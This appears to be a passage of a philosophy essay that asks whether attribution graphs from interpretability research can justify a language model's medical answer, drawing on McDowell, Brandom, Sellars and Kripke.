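In the Münster replies, McDowell follows Davidson in treating explanations by a person's reasons as one kind of causal explanation, and writes that he sees "no opposition between causality and freedom." The "because" in "the woman drained her pipes because she expected a frost" is an ordinary causal one. Readers often take McDowell to be contrasting reasons with causes, but he rejects Richard Rorty's description of what contrasts with the space of reasons as a space of causal relations to objects.

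*Cogito and Homo sapiens* gives two reasons for McDowell's choice of the word "law". He agrees with Bertrand Russell that the basic idea in natural science is a process that follows laws, and that talk of causes is secondary. He also thinks there are causal connections within the space of reasons.

A case from Pietroski (1996), another review of the book, illustrates what rational explanation adds to a causal story. Holmes and Watson observe the same scene, and only Holmes concludes that a snake killed the victim. The two men have different histories, and the scene affects their nervous systems differently. But Holmes also sees a connection between the evidence and the conclusion that Watson misses, and Watson changes his mind once he sees it too. Pietroski concludes that reasons "may be causes, but they are not mere causes."

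McDowell holds that reasons can be causes. It is therefore a bad argument against attribution graphs to say that they cannot show anyone's reasons because they show only causes. If the realm of law included everything causal, his contrast between it and the space of reasons would fail, because the woman's expectation of frost would belong to both.

A better argument is that a graph can make a bad answer as intelligible as a good one. If the model had told the doctor to ask about the patient's shoe size instead of her vision, Lindsey and colleagues could have traced that answer in the same way, and the explanation would have been no worse. A rational explanation of that answer would be much harder to find, because the doctor would have little reason to ask about shoe size.

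An attribution graph describes one network's response to one prompt and states no law, so it may seem odd to place it in the realm of law. McDowell has since conceded a more general version of this point, admitting in Willaschek's volume that his picture of what lies outside the space of reasons was too "monolithic". Much of what animals do, such as chasing squirrels, can be understood without citing a law. He now contrasts rational explanation with every other kind of explanation, and he grants that these other kinds have little in common. An account of a mechanism fits easily among them.

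The concession creates a difficulty for McDowell because, as Macdonald points out, biologists explain hearts and kidneys by what they are for. Such explanations don't depend on laws, but they do involve a standard, since a heart can fail to do what hearts are for. If natural science already includes standards of this kind, it is less obvious why it couldn't include the standards of reasoning. Macdonald expects McDowell to answer that the two sorts of standard differ, because a person, unlike a heart, can ask whether a supposed reason is a good one. But Macdonald thinks biology can narrow this gap further than McDowell supposes, partly because the reinforcement of learned behaviour is a kind of selection.

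The same event may fall under a law when described as a movement of muscles and be free when described as an action. But if everything people do falls under laws in some description, having another description can seem too little to make it free, and McDowell leaves this problem open. He could deny that laws cover everything, but he admits that they very plausibly cover the sub-personal machinery behind thought and action. So the fact that a neural network runs on fixed arithmetic does not by itself distinguish it, in McDowell's terms, from human beings, whose brains may be just as subject to law.

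### Second nature

If natural science leaves reasons out, they may look supernatural. McDowell describes two ways philosophers respond to this threat and wants to avoid both.

*Bald naturalism* tries to show that talk of reasons, properly understood, places things in the realm of law, usually by reducing it to scientific terms. *Rampant platonism* is the view that reasons form an order of their own, complete without reference to human beings, which people are somehow able to detect. Both views assume that nature is nothing more than the realm of law. The bald naturalist therefore tries to fit reasons into that realm, while the rampant platonist puts them outside nature.

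McDowell rejects the assumption. Upbringing turns some of the potentialities people are born with into a "second nature", a settled way of thinking and acting. He takes the idea from Aristotle's ethics. A child brought up decently comes to see that a friend's distress is a reason to help. It was a reason before she could see it, but she needed the upbringing to recognise it. McDowell extends the account from ethics to reasons of every kind, and thinks people come to recognise them mainly by learning a first language. He compares this development with puberty, since both are part of normal human maturation and neither is supernatural.

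McDowell deliberately builds little into the idea of second nature. A dog that rolls over on command has also acquired one, and he sees nothing rational in the special sense about that. Vices become second nature as readily as virtues do. So even if a way of thinking comes naturally to someone, she may be wrong about what is a reason for what. To find out, people have to examine what is a reason for what, using the ways of thinking they already have and correcting them as they go. McDowell borrows Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their ship while afloat in it. Neither a full history of a person's education nor a full record of a network's training would settle whether the resulting reasons are good.

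### Wright's criticism

Wright mainly objects that McDowell never explains how any of this helps. McDowell says that the demands of reason are essentially within reach of an ordinary human upbringing, and that this sets his view apart from rampant platonism. But a rampant platonist can accept the first claim and hold that ordinary schooling awakens a special, non-natural capacity for detecting reasons. Talk of upbringing also won't help someone who cannot see how the natural world could contain a demand of reason. She already knows that children learn to respond to such demands, and is asking what they are responding to.

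Wright would prefer McDowell to construct a theory. For arithmetic, he recommends first explaining how statements about numbers get their meaning and what it takes for them to be true. He thinks that if this explanation succeeds, no puzzle remains about where numbers are or how people could know about them. A similar account of talk about reasons might remove the puzzle about reasons. McDowell offers no such account because he thinks constructing theories of this kind is not a philosopher's job.

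McDowell's best answer is that he is treating the source of the puzzle. Demands of reason look out of place in nature only to someone who already thinks that nature is the realm of law. Second nature is a familiar example of something plainly natural that she does not ordinarily explain by laws. If she drops the assumption, she no longer needs a theory to reconcile reasons with nature. McDowell told the Münster colloquium that he regretted writing in the book that second nature gives reason a "foothold in the realm of law", because he seemed to be promising a theory of the connection. He needs reasons to be natural only in the sense of not being supernatural.

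He also says more there about how he differs from the rampant platonist, who thinks that the reasons come first and that it is a lucky accident human beings can detect them. McDowell thinks neither the reasons nor the human capacity to recognise them makes sense without the other. Colours are similar in one respect. McDowell thinks nobody can say what it is for a shirt to be yellow without mentioning how it looks to people, yet shirts really are yellow. This interdependence distinguishes his view from the platonist's, but it is easier to accept for ethics than for logic, as Wright had already suggested in his review. It is hard to believe that a valid argument owes its validity in any way to human nature.

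Ho, in *Naturalism and the Space of Reasons in Mind and World*, thinks that critics and defenders alike have misread McDowell's *Mind and World*. McDowell says in that book that nothing lies outside the conceptual, since whatever is the case is something a person could think. Ho infers that the realm of law lies inside the space of reasons, so there is no gulf between them. But Ho seems to be using "space of reasons" in a broader sense, to cover whatever people can think about, and he himself says that McDowell uses the phrase in two senses. People can think about a frozen pipe even if the pipe did not burst for a reason of its own.

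Ho grants that his reading still gives no positive account of how a baby is initiated into the space of reasons. If a newborn responds only to the sound of his mother's voice, it is unclear how he comes to respond to what she means, but if he responds to her meaning from the start, he doesn't need initiating. Sellars's story of Jones, who acquired his habits first and counted as knowing things later, is one way to explain the transition. McDowell could use it, but he thinks he doesn't need any such story.

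That may be so for someone who merely fears that reasons are spooky. Wright's complaint has more force when the question is *which* things respond to reasons. Nobody seriously doubts that adults do, and McDowell can point to their upbringing without explaining how it works. But a language model has been trained but has had no upbringing, so to decide whether it has acquired what a child acquires, we would need to know which features of an upbringing matter.

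### What the frog's eye tells the frog

McDowell's argument most relevant to circuits is in his 1994 paper "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (reprinted in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind*, 2002). It concerns how a whole animal relates to the mechanisms inside it. Philosophers call what a person sees, thinks or does "personal", and the processes inside them that make this possible "sub-personal".

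McDowell criticizes an early proposal by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Cognitive scientists describe the brain as a set of parts that pass information to one another. Dennett suggested that the contents of a person's consciousness are whatever information reaches the part that controls speech. On his account, a reader's visual system gives her a "presentiment" that there are pages in front of her, much as people sometimes feel that someone is looking over their shoulder. McDowell thinks this gets seeing wrong, because a person who sees a cat has the cat itself in view and can think about *that* cat, whereas a person with a hunch finds herself inclined to believe something and cannot tell why.

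McDowell develops the point with frogs, starting from a well-known scientific paper called "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain". The title contains a metaphor in which one part of the frog sends messages to another, but nothing is told to the frog itself. Yet the frog learns that something small and moving is in front of it. It learns this by looking at its surroundings, and it would be absurd to say that it learns by inspecting its own insides.

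Borrowing a phrase of Dennett's, McDowell calls the machinery inside an animal a "syntactic engine". Its behavior depends on the structure of the signals it receives, which mean nothing to it. The animal itself is a "semantic engine", because it really does find out about its environment. When scientists say the machinery interprets signals or forms hypotheses, they describe it *as if* it were a semantic engine. McDowell insists that this is no criticism. Such descriptions have to fit the physiological facts, and he thinks nobody knows how to make sense of an animal's abilities without them. A frog's competence would be a complete mystery if there were only uniform jelly inside it.

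But he thinks these accounts of information processing explain only what makes it possible for an animal to see (an *enabling* explanation), not what its seeing consists in (a *constitutive* explanation). McDowell argues that anyone who uses them as constitutive explanations is trying to make real content out of merely "as if" content, and will end up doubting whether animals have any real content at all.

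McDowell accepts that studying an animal's machinery can change our view of what the animal perceives, even though its perceiving does not consist in the workings of that machinery. Suppose a casual observer thinks that frogs see bugs, and physiologists then discover that the frog's visual system reacts to any small moving speck. He agrees that we should now credit the frog with less, and say that it learns at most of something bug-like at a certain place.

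The weakest step in McDowell's argument is the claim that content inside the machinery is only "as if". He makes this claim because the machinery responds to structure and not to meaning. But a frog is a physical thing too, and its muscles also respond to physical signals. In his view, the frog is different because it lives competently in an environment. A naturalist can answer that states of the frog's brain are also connected with that environment, and that these connections give them real content. If that is right, McDowell can no longer call their content merely "as if". He could still hold that the frog, not its optic nerve, sees the speck, and that the nerve's activity is only part of what makes this possible.

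### The pre-eclampsia graph and the level of the whole

The arrows in the pre-eclampsia graph are like the messages from the frog's eye to its brain. On McDowell's account, the labels give the features "as if" content. The labels aren't arbitrary, since the suppression experiment supported them, but the features have no knowledge of the patient. The graph is an enabling explanation of how the model could reach a sensible answer.

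This argument applies to humans as well as machines. A perfect record of a human doctor's brain activity would also be an enabling explanation of her question about vision, and would be just as unsuited to justify it. But we can also ask the doctor herself, and she can answer with facts about the patient and what they suggest.

Graphs can also play the role that physiology played in the frog example. In the heart case, the features for the rival diagnosis received weak input, which is some reason not to say that the model compared the two conditions, even if its question about chest pain was sensible. In the pre-eclampsia case, the graph supports a description that credits the model with more, provided there is something that description could be true of.

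It is hard to say what that would be. The network is the most obvious of several candidates, but it is the counterpart of a brain, and McDowell warns people not to identify themselves with their brains. He says that a brain "knows nothing and understands nothing", and that what lies outside its inputs makes no difference to it. The network in the medical example was in the same position, as the case of the mistyped blood pressure showed.

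Another candidate is the small set of reportable internal representations that Anthropic's researchers found. This set looks like the beginnings of a personal level, since it separates what the model can talk about from what merely goes on inside it. But it closely resembles Dennett's proposal that a person's thoughts are the information in the brain that is available for speech. McDowell's objection would apply again, because a reportable state is still a state of a part of the system. Its being reportable helps explain how there could be a thinker, but doesn't show that there is one.

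A third possibility is that the personal level belongs to the doctor, and the model is one of her instruments, like a stethoscope. This fits the medical example well, because she has the patient in front of her, can notice that the reading is wrong, and is the one who decides to ask about vision. It fits less well when a model works through a long task unsupervised, because there may be nobody else who considered the reasons for a particular step.

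The remaining candidate is the model as a whole, together with what it says and does over time. McDowell's standards for animals and for reasoners differ here. A frog qualifies as a semantic engine by living competently in its surroundings, without language. To respond to reasons as reasons, a creature also needs language and the ability to question those reasons. A language model produces language and often gives an apt answer when a user asks why it said something, but it has no body to keep alive. A model that operates a computer, sees the results and corrects its mistakes has something more like surroundings, though McDowell might ask why mistakes there would matter to it. His account assumes a creature that was an animal before it learned to talk, and he gives no test for one that began with language.

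## Brandom on commitments, entitlements and the practice of asking for reasons

Robert Brandom, McDowell's colleague at the University of Pittsburgh, explains the space of reasons by what people do when they talk, so he comes closer to saying what something would have to do to respond to reasons. If a woman tells her neighbour that the bus has gone, he may give up and walk. If the bus then passes him, he can fairly complain to her, and she owes him an explanation. Brandom thinks that talk of a space of reasons is an abstraction from exchanges like this.

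Brandom set out the theory at length in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and more briefly in *Articulating Reasons* (2000), a book of essays. In *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, Brandom (1995) replied to a paper by McDowell, agreeing with all of it but complaining that it left something out. McDowell writes as though a person could occupy the space of reasons alone, whereas Brandom thinks it exists only among people who give each other reasons and ask for them.

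### What a speaker takes on

For Brandom, asserting something means undertaking a commitment, and *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing* describes two sides of this. When a woman tells her neighbour that the bus has gone, she lends the claim her authority. He may now use it in his own reasoning, and if someone asks him how he knows, he can say that she told him. She also becomes responsible for justifying the claim if anyone appropriately challenges it.

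Suppose someone says that the bus has left. Her commitment is what the claim binds her to, and her entitlement is her right to make it. If she was only guessing, she is just as committed as if she had watched the bus leave, but she isn't entitled to the claim. Brandom argues that asking for reasons would be pointless if people were automatically entitled to whatever they said.

People can be committed to more than they realise. Brandom gives the example of a copper coin in his interview with Marshall, *between saying and doing*. Anyone who calls the coin copper is committed to its melting at 1085°C, even if they don't know copper's melting point, because the public meaning of the word determines the commitment.

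Scorekeeping is Brandom's term for keeping track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to. Everyone in a conversation keeps score on everyone else and on themselves, and to understand a remark is to know how it changes the score. There is no official scorer, so two people's scores can differ.

Brandom compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. In *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, Laurier (2009) argues that this comparison cannot be right, partly because people are normally permitted to do whatever they are obliged to do, while Brandom needs to allow that speakers can be committed to claims without being entitled to them. Laurier also doubts that commitment is really a normative notion. If it isn't, a naturalist might be able to describe what speakers are committed to in purely causal terms, and the normativist's case would have to rest on entitlement.

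In Brandom's view, commitments and entitlements exist only because people treat one another as having them. He takes from Hegel the idea that this has to be mutual. Someone who thinks she is a good philosopher may be wrong, but if the people she regards as good philosophers also regard her as one, she has a standing that her own opinion could not give her.

If people's attitudes create these standings, it may seem that people also decide what is true. Sellars's shared intentions raised a similar worry, since a community might intend to treat dreams as evidence about share prices. Brandom, in *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, replies by comparing two claims, which come to this if we change his example slightly:

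- The leaf is red.
- I am now in a position to say that the leaf is red.

Whenever I may properly say "Leaves are red", I may also properly say "I may properly say that leaves are red". But only the second claim is incompatible with "Rational beings never evolved", since leaves could have been red with nobody there to say so. The two claims rule out different things, so they differ in content, and the first is not about what anyone may say.

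This shows that a whole community can be entitled to a false claim, but not that it can be wrong about what counts as evidence, which was the point of the dream example. Brandom's better answer to that example is that the community has no special authority. A single dissenter can keep a score on which nobody who consults dreams is entitled to an opinion about share prices. But if someone asks what makes her score the right one, Brandom can only point to her reasons, which other scorekeepers will assess in turn.

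### Why the parrot asserts nothing

A parrot can learn to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and a thermometer's needle moves when the temperature drops below 70 degrees. Both have what Brandom calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, a dependable tendency to respond to one kind of thing and not to others. A person who reports colours or temperatures has the same tendency, and may be no more accurate.

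The person also knows that if the thing is red, it is coloured and isn't green, and that its being scarlet would be a reason to call it red. The parrot knows none of this, and it doesn't take its words back when it learns that the thing is green. Because it wouldn't know what it was committing itself to, Brandom concludes that it has made no commitment, only a noise that sounds like a claim.

A reliabilist could answer Sellars by saying that the thermometer knows nothing because it has no beliefs. Brandom agrees, but asks what having a belief requires. He thinks a state is a belief only if it can serve as a reason and have reasons given for it. If he is right, the reliabilist needs the concept of a reason to explain what a belief is, even before asking which beliefs are knowledge.

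Brandom makes the same point about children. A twenty-month-old toddler says clearly, "The house is on fire." He is not claiming that it is, because he doesn't know what follows from this or what would be evidence for it. His seven-year-old sister, saying the same words, knows that the family should get out and that smoke in the kitchen would be evidence for what she says. The parents might still be wise to check the kitchen after hearing the toddler, as they would after hearing a smoke alarm.

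The sister doesn't need to know everything that follows from her claim. Brandom requires only a rough practical grasp of some of its consequences and some of the evidence for it, so there doesn't have to be an exact age at which a child starts making claims. He also allows that someone could just believe that cows look goofy and draw no conclusions from it, but he doesn't think that all of a person's beliefs could be like that.

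An engineer might wire a thermometer to a second display that lit up "not hot" whenever the needle fell. Brandom would want more than this reliable sequence. A speaker who fails to draw a consequence has made a mistake, and Brandom doesn't think regularities alone can determine what counts as a mistake.

deVries (2011), in *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness*, objects that the account leaves out sensation. Iron reliably rusts in water, and Brandom distinguishes a person's seeing from this only by the beliefs that her responses lead to. Sellars thought that someone who sees a red thing also has a sensation of red. This is a serious gap in a theory of perception, but it matters less to a theory of assertion. Brandom separates sentience, the wakeful awareness that people share with cats, from sapience, or understanding, and it is sapience that he is trying to explain.

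### A diagnosis as a score sheet

Suppose a doctor reads the record of the woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and tells a colleague, "She probably has pre-eclampsia." The colleague can now enter several things in his score for the doctor:

- She is committed to the patient's having high blood pressure and possibly being in danger, and to its being worth asking about her vision and testing her urine for protein.
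- She has ruled out that the patient's blood pressure is normal, and that a gallbladder disorder explains everything. In Brandom's terms, two claims are incompatible if commitment to one removes entitlement to the other.
- She would be entitled to the diagnosis by the reading of 162/98, the headache, the pain and the liver enzymes, since these can be signs of pre-eclampsia. The word of a specialist who had examined the patient might also be enough.

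Some of these connections are stronger than others. Anyone who says that the patient has pre-eclampsia is committed to her having high blood pressure. The symptoms entitle the doctor to her diagnosis but don't commit anyone to it, so the colleague could accept all the symptoms and still suspect the gallbladder.

The colleague then objects that a nurse typed the reading into the wrong record and that it belongs to the woman in the next bed. The doctor is still committed to her diagnosis until she withdraws it, but on the colleague's score she is no longer entitled to it, though she may be on her own. His objection is itself a claim, so she can ask him how he knows, and if he has no answer she can reasonably keep to her view. If he answers that he watched the nurse do it, she should either withdraw the diagnosis or find better grounds for it.

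A researcher joins them. The doctor had put the case to a language model, which suggested asking about vision, and the researcher has traced how it reached that answer. He shows them the attribution graph and says the answer depended on the model's features for pre-eclampsia. The doctor then takes the patient's blood pressure herself and finds that it is 160/100.

| What happens | Is the doctor committed to the diagnosis? | Is she entitled to it, on the colleague's score? |
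|---|---|---|
| She says that the patient probably has pre-eclampsia | Yes | Yes |
| The colleague shows that the reading was another patient's | Yes | No |
| The researcher cites the attribution graph | Yes | No |
| She measures the patient's blood pressure at 160/100 | Yes | Yes |

The third row leaves the doctor's score unchanged because the researcher is making a separate claim, which has its own score. He claims that features with a certain label were active and that the answer depended on them. The claim is his and not the graph's, since a diagram can't undertake commitments. It commits him to expecting a different answer when he suppresses those features, and it rules out that the answer depended instead on something the graph left unexplained. The suppression experiment and whatever he did to check the labels help entitle him to the claim. If the colleague doubts a label, the researcher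 has to defend it.

Even if he defends his claim about the model's processing well, the doctor is still not entitled to her diagnosis. Someone would have to make and defend the further claim that when the model processes a case in this way, the patient usually has pre-eclampsia. The colleague has already given a reason not to rely on that claim here, since the model was working from the same wrong reading.

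The graph would have been more useful against a different objection. If the colleague had said that the model brings up eyesight whenever the word "headache" appears, the researcher's claim would have addressed the objection directly.

Anyone who cites a blood pressure reading must likewise be ready to say that the cuff fitted and that the number is in the right record. So Brandom gives us no reason to think that graphs are a worse kind of evidence than readings. His account implies only that both need a person to cite and defend them. In practice, they differ in what supports the inferences drawn from them. Doctors already accept the inference from high blood pressure in a pregnant woman to possible pre-eclampsia, and can say why. The inference from an active feature to a fact about the patient depends on how well the model has done with other patients.

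### Calling someone a knower

Once the doctor has measured the patient's blood pressure, her colleague might say that the doctor *knows* the patient probably has pre-eclampsia. Philosophers traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief. Brandom keeps the three parts but asks what the colleague is doing when he says this. The colleague attributes to the doctor a commitment, which corresponds to belief, and an entitlement to that commitment, which corresponds to justification. He also endorses the claim himself, which corresponds to truth.

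Brandom's example for the third part is a woman in a dark room who seems to see a candle ten feet away. An onlooker knows there is a mirror five feet in front of her and no candle behind it. He can agree that she believes there is a candle there and has good reason to. He can't say she knows it, because then he would also be saying there is a candle there.

On this view, when the colleague calls the doctor's belief true, he is endorsing it, not reporting a special property of it. Brandom compares this to promising to drive a friend to the airport, which does not describe the drive. Even when the colleague says that the laboratory knows the patient's protein level and he doesn't, he is endorsing the laboratory's answer in advance, whatever it is.

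Sellars had said that to call something knowledge is to do more than describe it, and the third part of Brandom's account could explain what more we do. The colleague shares the doctor's risk, because if she turns out to be wrong, so does he. Someone could give a complete account of what caused her belief without taking that risk. Brandom also told Marshall that, unlike Sellars, he thinks normative words can both do this and state facts.

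### The expert who cannot say how she knows

Sellars required Jones to know that his own colour reports were reliable. In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, Brandom thinks this requirement is too strong. He imagines an archaeologist who has learned over the years to tell Toltec from Aztec pottery by looking at it. She can't point to any feature that distinguishes them, and she doesn't trust her impressions, so she confirms them with a microscope and chemical tests before she publishes anything. Her colleagues have noticed that her impressions are nearly always right. When the tests confirm her impression that a piece is Toltec, they may well say that she knew it was Toltec before she tested it.

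Brandom agrees with them that people can be justified without being able to justify what they believe. But somebody still has a reason, in this case the archaeologist's colleagues. To treat her as reliable is to accept an inference from "she thinks, on looking at it, that this piece is Toltec" to "this piece is probably Toltec", so her belief becomes a reason for theirs. Reliability therefore also belongs in the space of reasons, once we accept that some of the reasons for a person's belief may be held by other people.

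Such cases are rarer than they seem. Brandom has heard that people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex think they do it by sight when they really do it by smell. Even if that is true, most of them presumably know they are good at it, which gives them a reason for what they believe about each chick. A real counterexample to Sellars needs someone who forms a belief reliably without thinking she is reliable. Brandom admits there is something irresponsible about believing like this. He compares it to faith, but thinks it can still amount to knowledge.

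Brandom doesn't think everyone could always be in the archaeologist's position. In a community where nobody ever had reasons for a belief, nobody could regard anyone as reliable, because regarding someone as reliable already means having a reason to believe what they say. Its members would be like measuring instruments with no one to read them. Knowledge without reasons is therefore possible only as an exception, among people who mostly do have reasons.

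Brandom also uses an example of Alvin Goldman's to argue that the natural facts do not always settle whether someone is reliable. A man looks at a red barn in good light and believes that it is a barn. He does not know that people in this county like to build realistic barn fronts, and that this is the only real barn among 999 fakes. He is therefore unreliable at identifying barns in the county. Suppose that the state's other 99 counties have only real barns, but that fakes are the rule in the rest of the country. He is then very reliable in the state as a whole and unreliable in the country as a whole. All of these descriptions are true of him. Brandom sees nothing in nature that makes one of them the right one to use, and treats each as the basis of a different inference. We have good reason to infer that it is a barn from the man's believing so and being in this state, but not from his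 believing so and being in this county.

A naturalist can reply that people's purposes pick out the right description, and that purposes are natural too. That may well work for barns, but a naturalist who says it concedes that a success rate means little until someone has decided what the rate is for. The same is true of a medical model that does very well on textbook cases and badly on patients who have two conditions at once. To know how far to trust it with her patient, a doctor has to decide which cases to group that patient with.

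### McDowell's defence of Sellars

McDowell thinks that Sellars's requirement is right and that Brandom rejects it because he misunderstands what support is. Brandom assumes that whatever supports a claim must be a premise from which someone could infer it. On that assumption, if Jones had to appeal to his own reliability, he would be reasoning, "I feel inclined to say this is green, and I'm usually right, so it must be green," which is not what it is like to see that something is green.

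McDowell points out that Sellars recognised a second kind of support. If someone challenges Jones, he can say "This is a good light for telling colours" or "I can tell a green thing when I see one." With either reply, he tells the challenger that he is in a position to see what colour the thing is. He can have both in mind while he is looking, but he is not inferring the colour from either. So Jones can know the colour by looking, without inference, and still be required to understand his own authority.

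McDowell also rejects Brandom's way of separating entitlement from truth. When there is a candle in front of the woman and she sees that it is there, her entitlement guarantees that there is a candle. When there is a mirror, she only seems to see a candle. She can't tell the two situations apart, but McDowell doesn't think it follows that her grounds are equally good in both. On his view, the quality of her grounds depends partly on luck, since she did nothing to keep mirrors out of the room. He accepts this because he thinks it is a mistake to expect a perfect standing in the space of reasons that doesn't depend on how the world happens to be.

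Čukljević (2021), in *McDowell and Brandom on Observational Knowledge*, finds that McDowell's arguments about knowledge face serious difficulty and recommends that he concentrate on his arguments about meaning. Turbanti (2019), in *A Paradox of Inferentialism*, discusses one of the arguments about meaning, in which McDowell argues that when an observer applies a concept like green to something in plain view, the only role inference could have is the paradoxical one of justifying the observer's judgement by appeal to that same judgement.

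McDowell's point about the second kind of support answers the charge that Sellars turned seeing into inferring, but it doesn't show that the archaeologist lacks knowledge before she does her tests. Sellars's requirement implies that she lacks it, and people who share her colleagues' reaction will take that as a reason to give the requirement up. McDowell and Brandom agree that she couldn't know by looking that a piece is Toltec if she had no idea what follows from its being Toltec. But McDowell thinks she must also be able to vouch for her own reliability, while Brandom thinks it is enough if somebody else can.

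### What a speaker can do, and what it is made of

Brandom's account still excludes many creatures. He thinks that dogs and toddlers, strictly speaking, have no beliefs, only states that resemble them, whereas McDowell is willing to say that animals know things in a sense of their own. But Brandom excludes them because of what they can't do. He told Marshall that for Kant, whom he follows in this, the difference between knowers and other natural creatures is "not ontological, but deontological". Knowers are distinguished by the fact that others can hold them responsible for what they think and do, and can ask for their reasons, rather than by what they are made of. In *From Empiricism to Expressivism*, Brandom likewise credits Kant with the idea that judgements bring with them "a standing obligation to have reasons".

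This makes Brandom's the most open of the three normativist accounts to things that aren't animals. McDowell's thinkers were animals before they learned to talk. Brandom says that sentience is exclusively biological as far as anyone yet understands it, but his account of assertion doesn't depend on sentience. A parrot is alive and can see, but he denies that it asserts anything because it can't tell what follows from its words.

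Brandom discussed artificial intelligence with Marshall in the same spirit, and advised people working on it to think about scorekeeping. He doubted that programmers could build the ability to make claims by combining simpler abilities that involve no language, but he did not say that a machine is the wrong sort of thing to make a claim. By his standards, whether a language model can make one depends on whether it can keep score and whether others can hold it to what it says.

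## Three separate claims in the objection to mechanistic justification

Sellars, McDowell and Brandom disagree about what it takes to enter the space of reasons, but none of them thinks that a description of causes is enough to put a claim there. Someone who applies their view to interpretability research can argue as follows:

1. To justify a decision is to place it in the space of reasons.
2. An attribution graph describes what caused a decision.
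3. No description of causes places a decision in the space of reasons.
4. So an attribution graph cannot justify a decision.

The argument is valid, and it would rule out a view that some researchers hold. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that a trained network contains implicit explanations of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They compare a model that nobody can see inside to an oracle, whose prophecies people can believe only on outside grounds such as its track record. They think interpretability researchers should believe a model's outputs because of the content of the explanation inside it, and not merely because of its track record.

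Premise 3 does most of the work, and it is ambiguous. A supporter may have any of these claims in mind:

- The entailment claim: no causal description by itself entails that a decision is justified.
- The meaning claim: no causal description fixes what a state means or which outputs are mistakes, so a circuit cannot be the system's reason for its answer.
- The answerability claim: only someone who can answer for a claim can justify it, and neither a circuit nor the model containing it can do that.

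### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740, David Hume complained that writers on morals moved from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining how the second followed from the first. The entailment claim extends his complaint to justification. Suppose a researcher lists everything in the graph about the pre-eclampsia answer, including what happened when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed some of the features. Someone who accepts the whole list and denies that the answer was justified may be unreasonable, but she has not contradicted herself.

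The logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960 that Hume's point needs careful wording. "The pre-eclampsia features were active" entails "either the pre-eclampsia features were active or the answer was justified", which seems to take us from an "is" to something partly about "ought". But the either-or sentence gives no reason to think that the answer was justified, and it would follow just as well with "purple" in place of "justified". The entailment claim is about the plain conclusion that the decision is justified, so Prior's example does not refute it.

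### Plus and quus

The meaning claim owes most to Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses in detail. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so she should have answered 5. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but it fits every sum she has ever done. The sceptic lets her cite any fact about her mind or past behaviour, and argues that none of them shows she meant plus.

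The same problem arises for a network, even though researchers can know every weight in it. Suppose a network adds correctly up to ten digits but doesn't carry when the numbers are longer. It may be adding and making mistakes with long numbers, or it may be correctly computing another operation that matches addition only up to ten digits. Researchers can trace how it produces every answer, but the traces fit both descriptions. Calling the network a machine for adding doesn't settle the question. Kripke considered this reply and pointed out that machines break down, and that we can't call something a breakdown unless we already know what the machine was supposed to do.

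*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) uses Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and merely acting in accordance with it. A computer running a program does not literally follow the program's rules. It needs no more understanding than a vending machine needs to take coins and release a can.

If the meaning claim is true, the pre-eclampsia circuit isn't the model's reason for its answer. The reason would have to be a consideration such as *the patient probably has pre-eclampsia*, and the causal description wouldn't determine whether the features mean this or something else.

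### Justifying as something people do

In law, giving reasons is an act, an idea that *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) takes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. The paper treats the explanation of a decision as one part of its justification. The thought behind the answerability claim is that a judge who gives reasons for a ruling can be questioned about them on appeal, while a diagram of the judge's brain could not be.

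But "justify" has two uses. A doctor justifies her question when she defends it to a colleague. People also say that a blood pressure of 162/98 justifies the question, although a number can't be held answerable for anything. The answerability claim is plausible if "justify" means defending a decision, but if it means supporting one, the claim rules out the blood pressure reading as well as the graph.

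### Holding one claim without the others

A person can consistently accept any one of these claims without accepting the other two, so each claim needs its own argument.

A philosopher might think that a network's training fixes what its features mean, and that evidence can support a diagnosis even if nobody can defend it. She could still accept the entailment claim, that no list of causes entails that the evidence is good, while rejecting the objection's other two claims.

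A hospital administrator might define a justified decision as one produced by a process that keeps patients alive. On this definition, a causal description can entail that a decision is justified, and nobody has to answer for the decision. Of the three claims, he accepts only the one about meaning. He can agree with Kripke's sceptic that causes don't determine meanings, because he can count survivors without knowing what any feature means.

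A sociologist might think that a claim is justified when the person who made it has answered every challenge to the community's satisfaction. Whether someone has done so is a causal matter, and she may also think that causes fix meanings. But she thinks circuits and today's models don't answer challenges, so she accepts only the answerability claim.

The administrator's definition is consistent, though it is a bad one, because a process can save lives on the whole and still produce some foolish decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a less artificial example, also consistent, of how someone could accept one of the claims and reject another. Most philosophers accept that a word's meaning makes some uses of it correct and others incorrect. Several of them, including Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, deny that this alone obliges anyone to use the word correctly.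 If they are right, scientists might be able to say what a state means without deriving an "ought" from an "is".

The claims also lead to different conclusions, all weaker than the statement that a graph cannot justify a decision. If the entailment claim is true, the graph can't justify the decision by itself. The meaning claim implies that the circuit is not the model's reason, but the graph could still be evidence for the doctor. Under the answerability claim, a person can still cite the graph in defending the decision.

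### However complete the graph becomes

A normativist who calls a graph *categorically* the wrong kind of thing means that no improvement to the graph would help. She can't support this claim by pointing to error nodes or mislabelled features, since better tools might remove them.

The entailment claim easily passes this test because it covers all causal descriptions, and a causal description remains one however much researchers add to it.

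Better tools would not refute Kripke's sceptic either, because she grants all the facts at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* explains why more facts would not be enough. A theory of meaning needs a set of basic facts and a principle that leads from those facts to meanings. Without the principle, we could match facts to meanings "in any old way". A perfect graph would supply more of the facts but not the principle. This doesn't rule out such a principle, and if someone found one, causes would fix meanings after all. Kripke argues against the candidates one at a time, so a new candidate could reopen the question.

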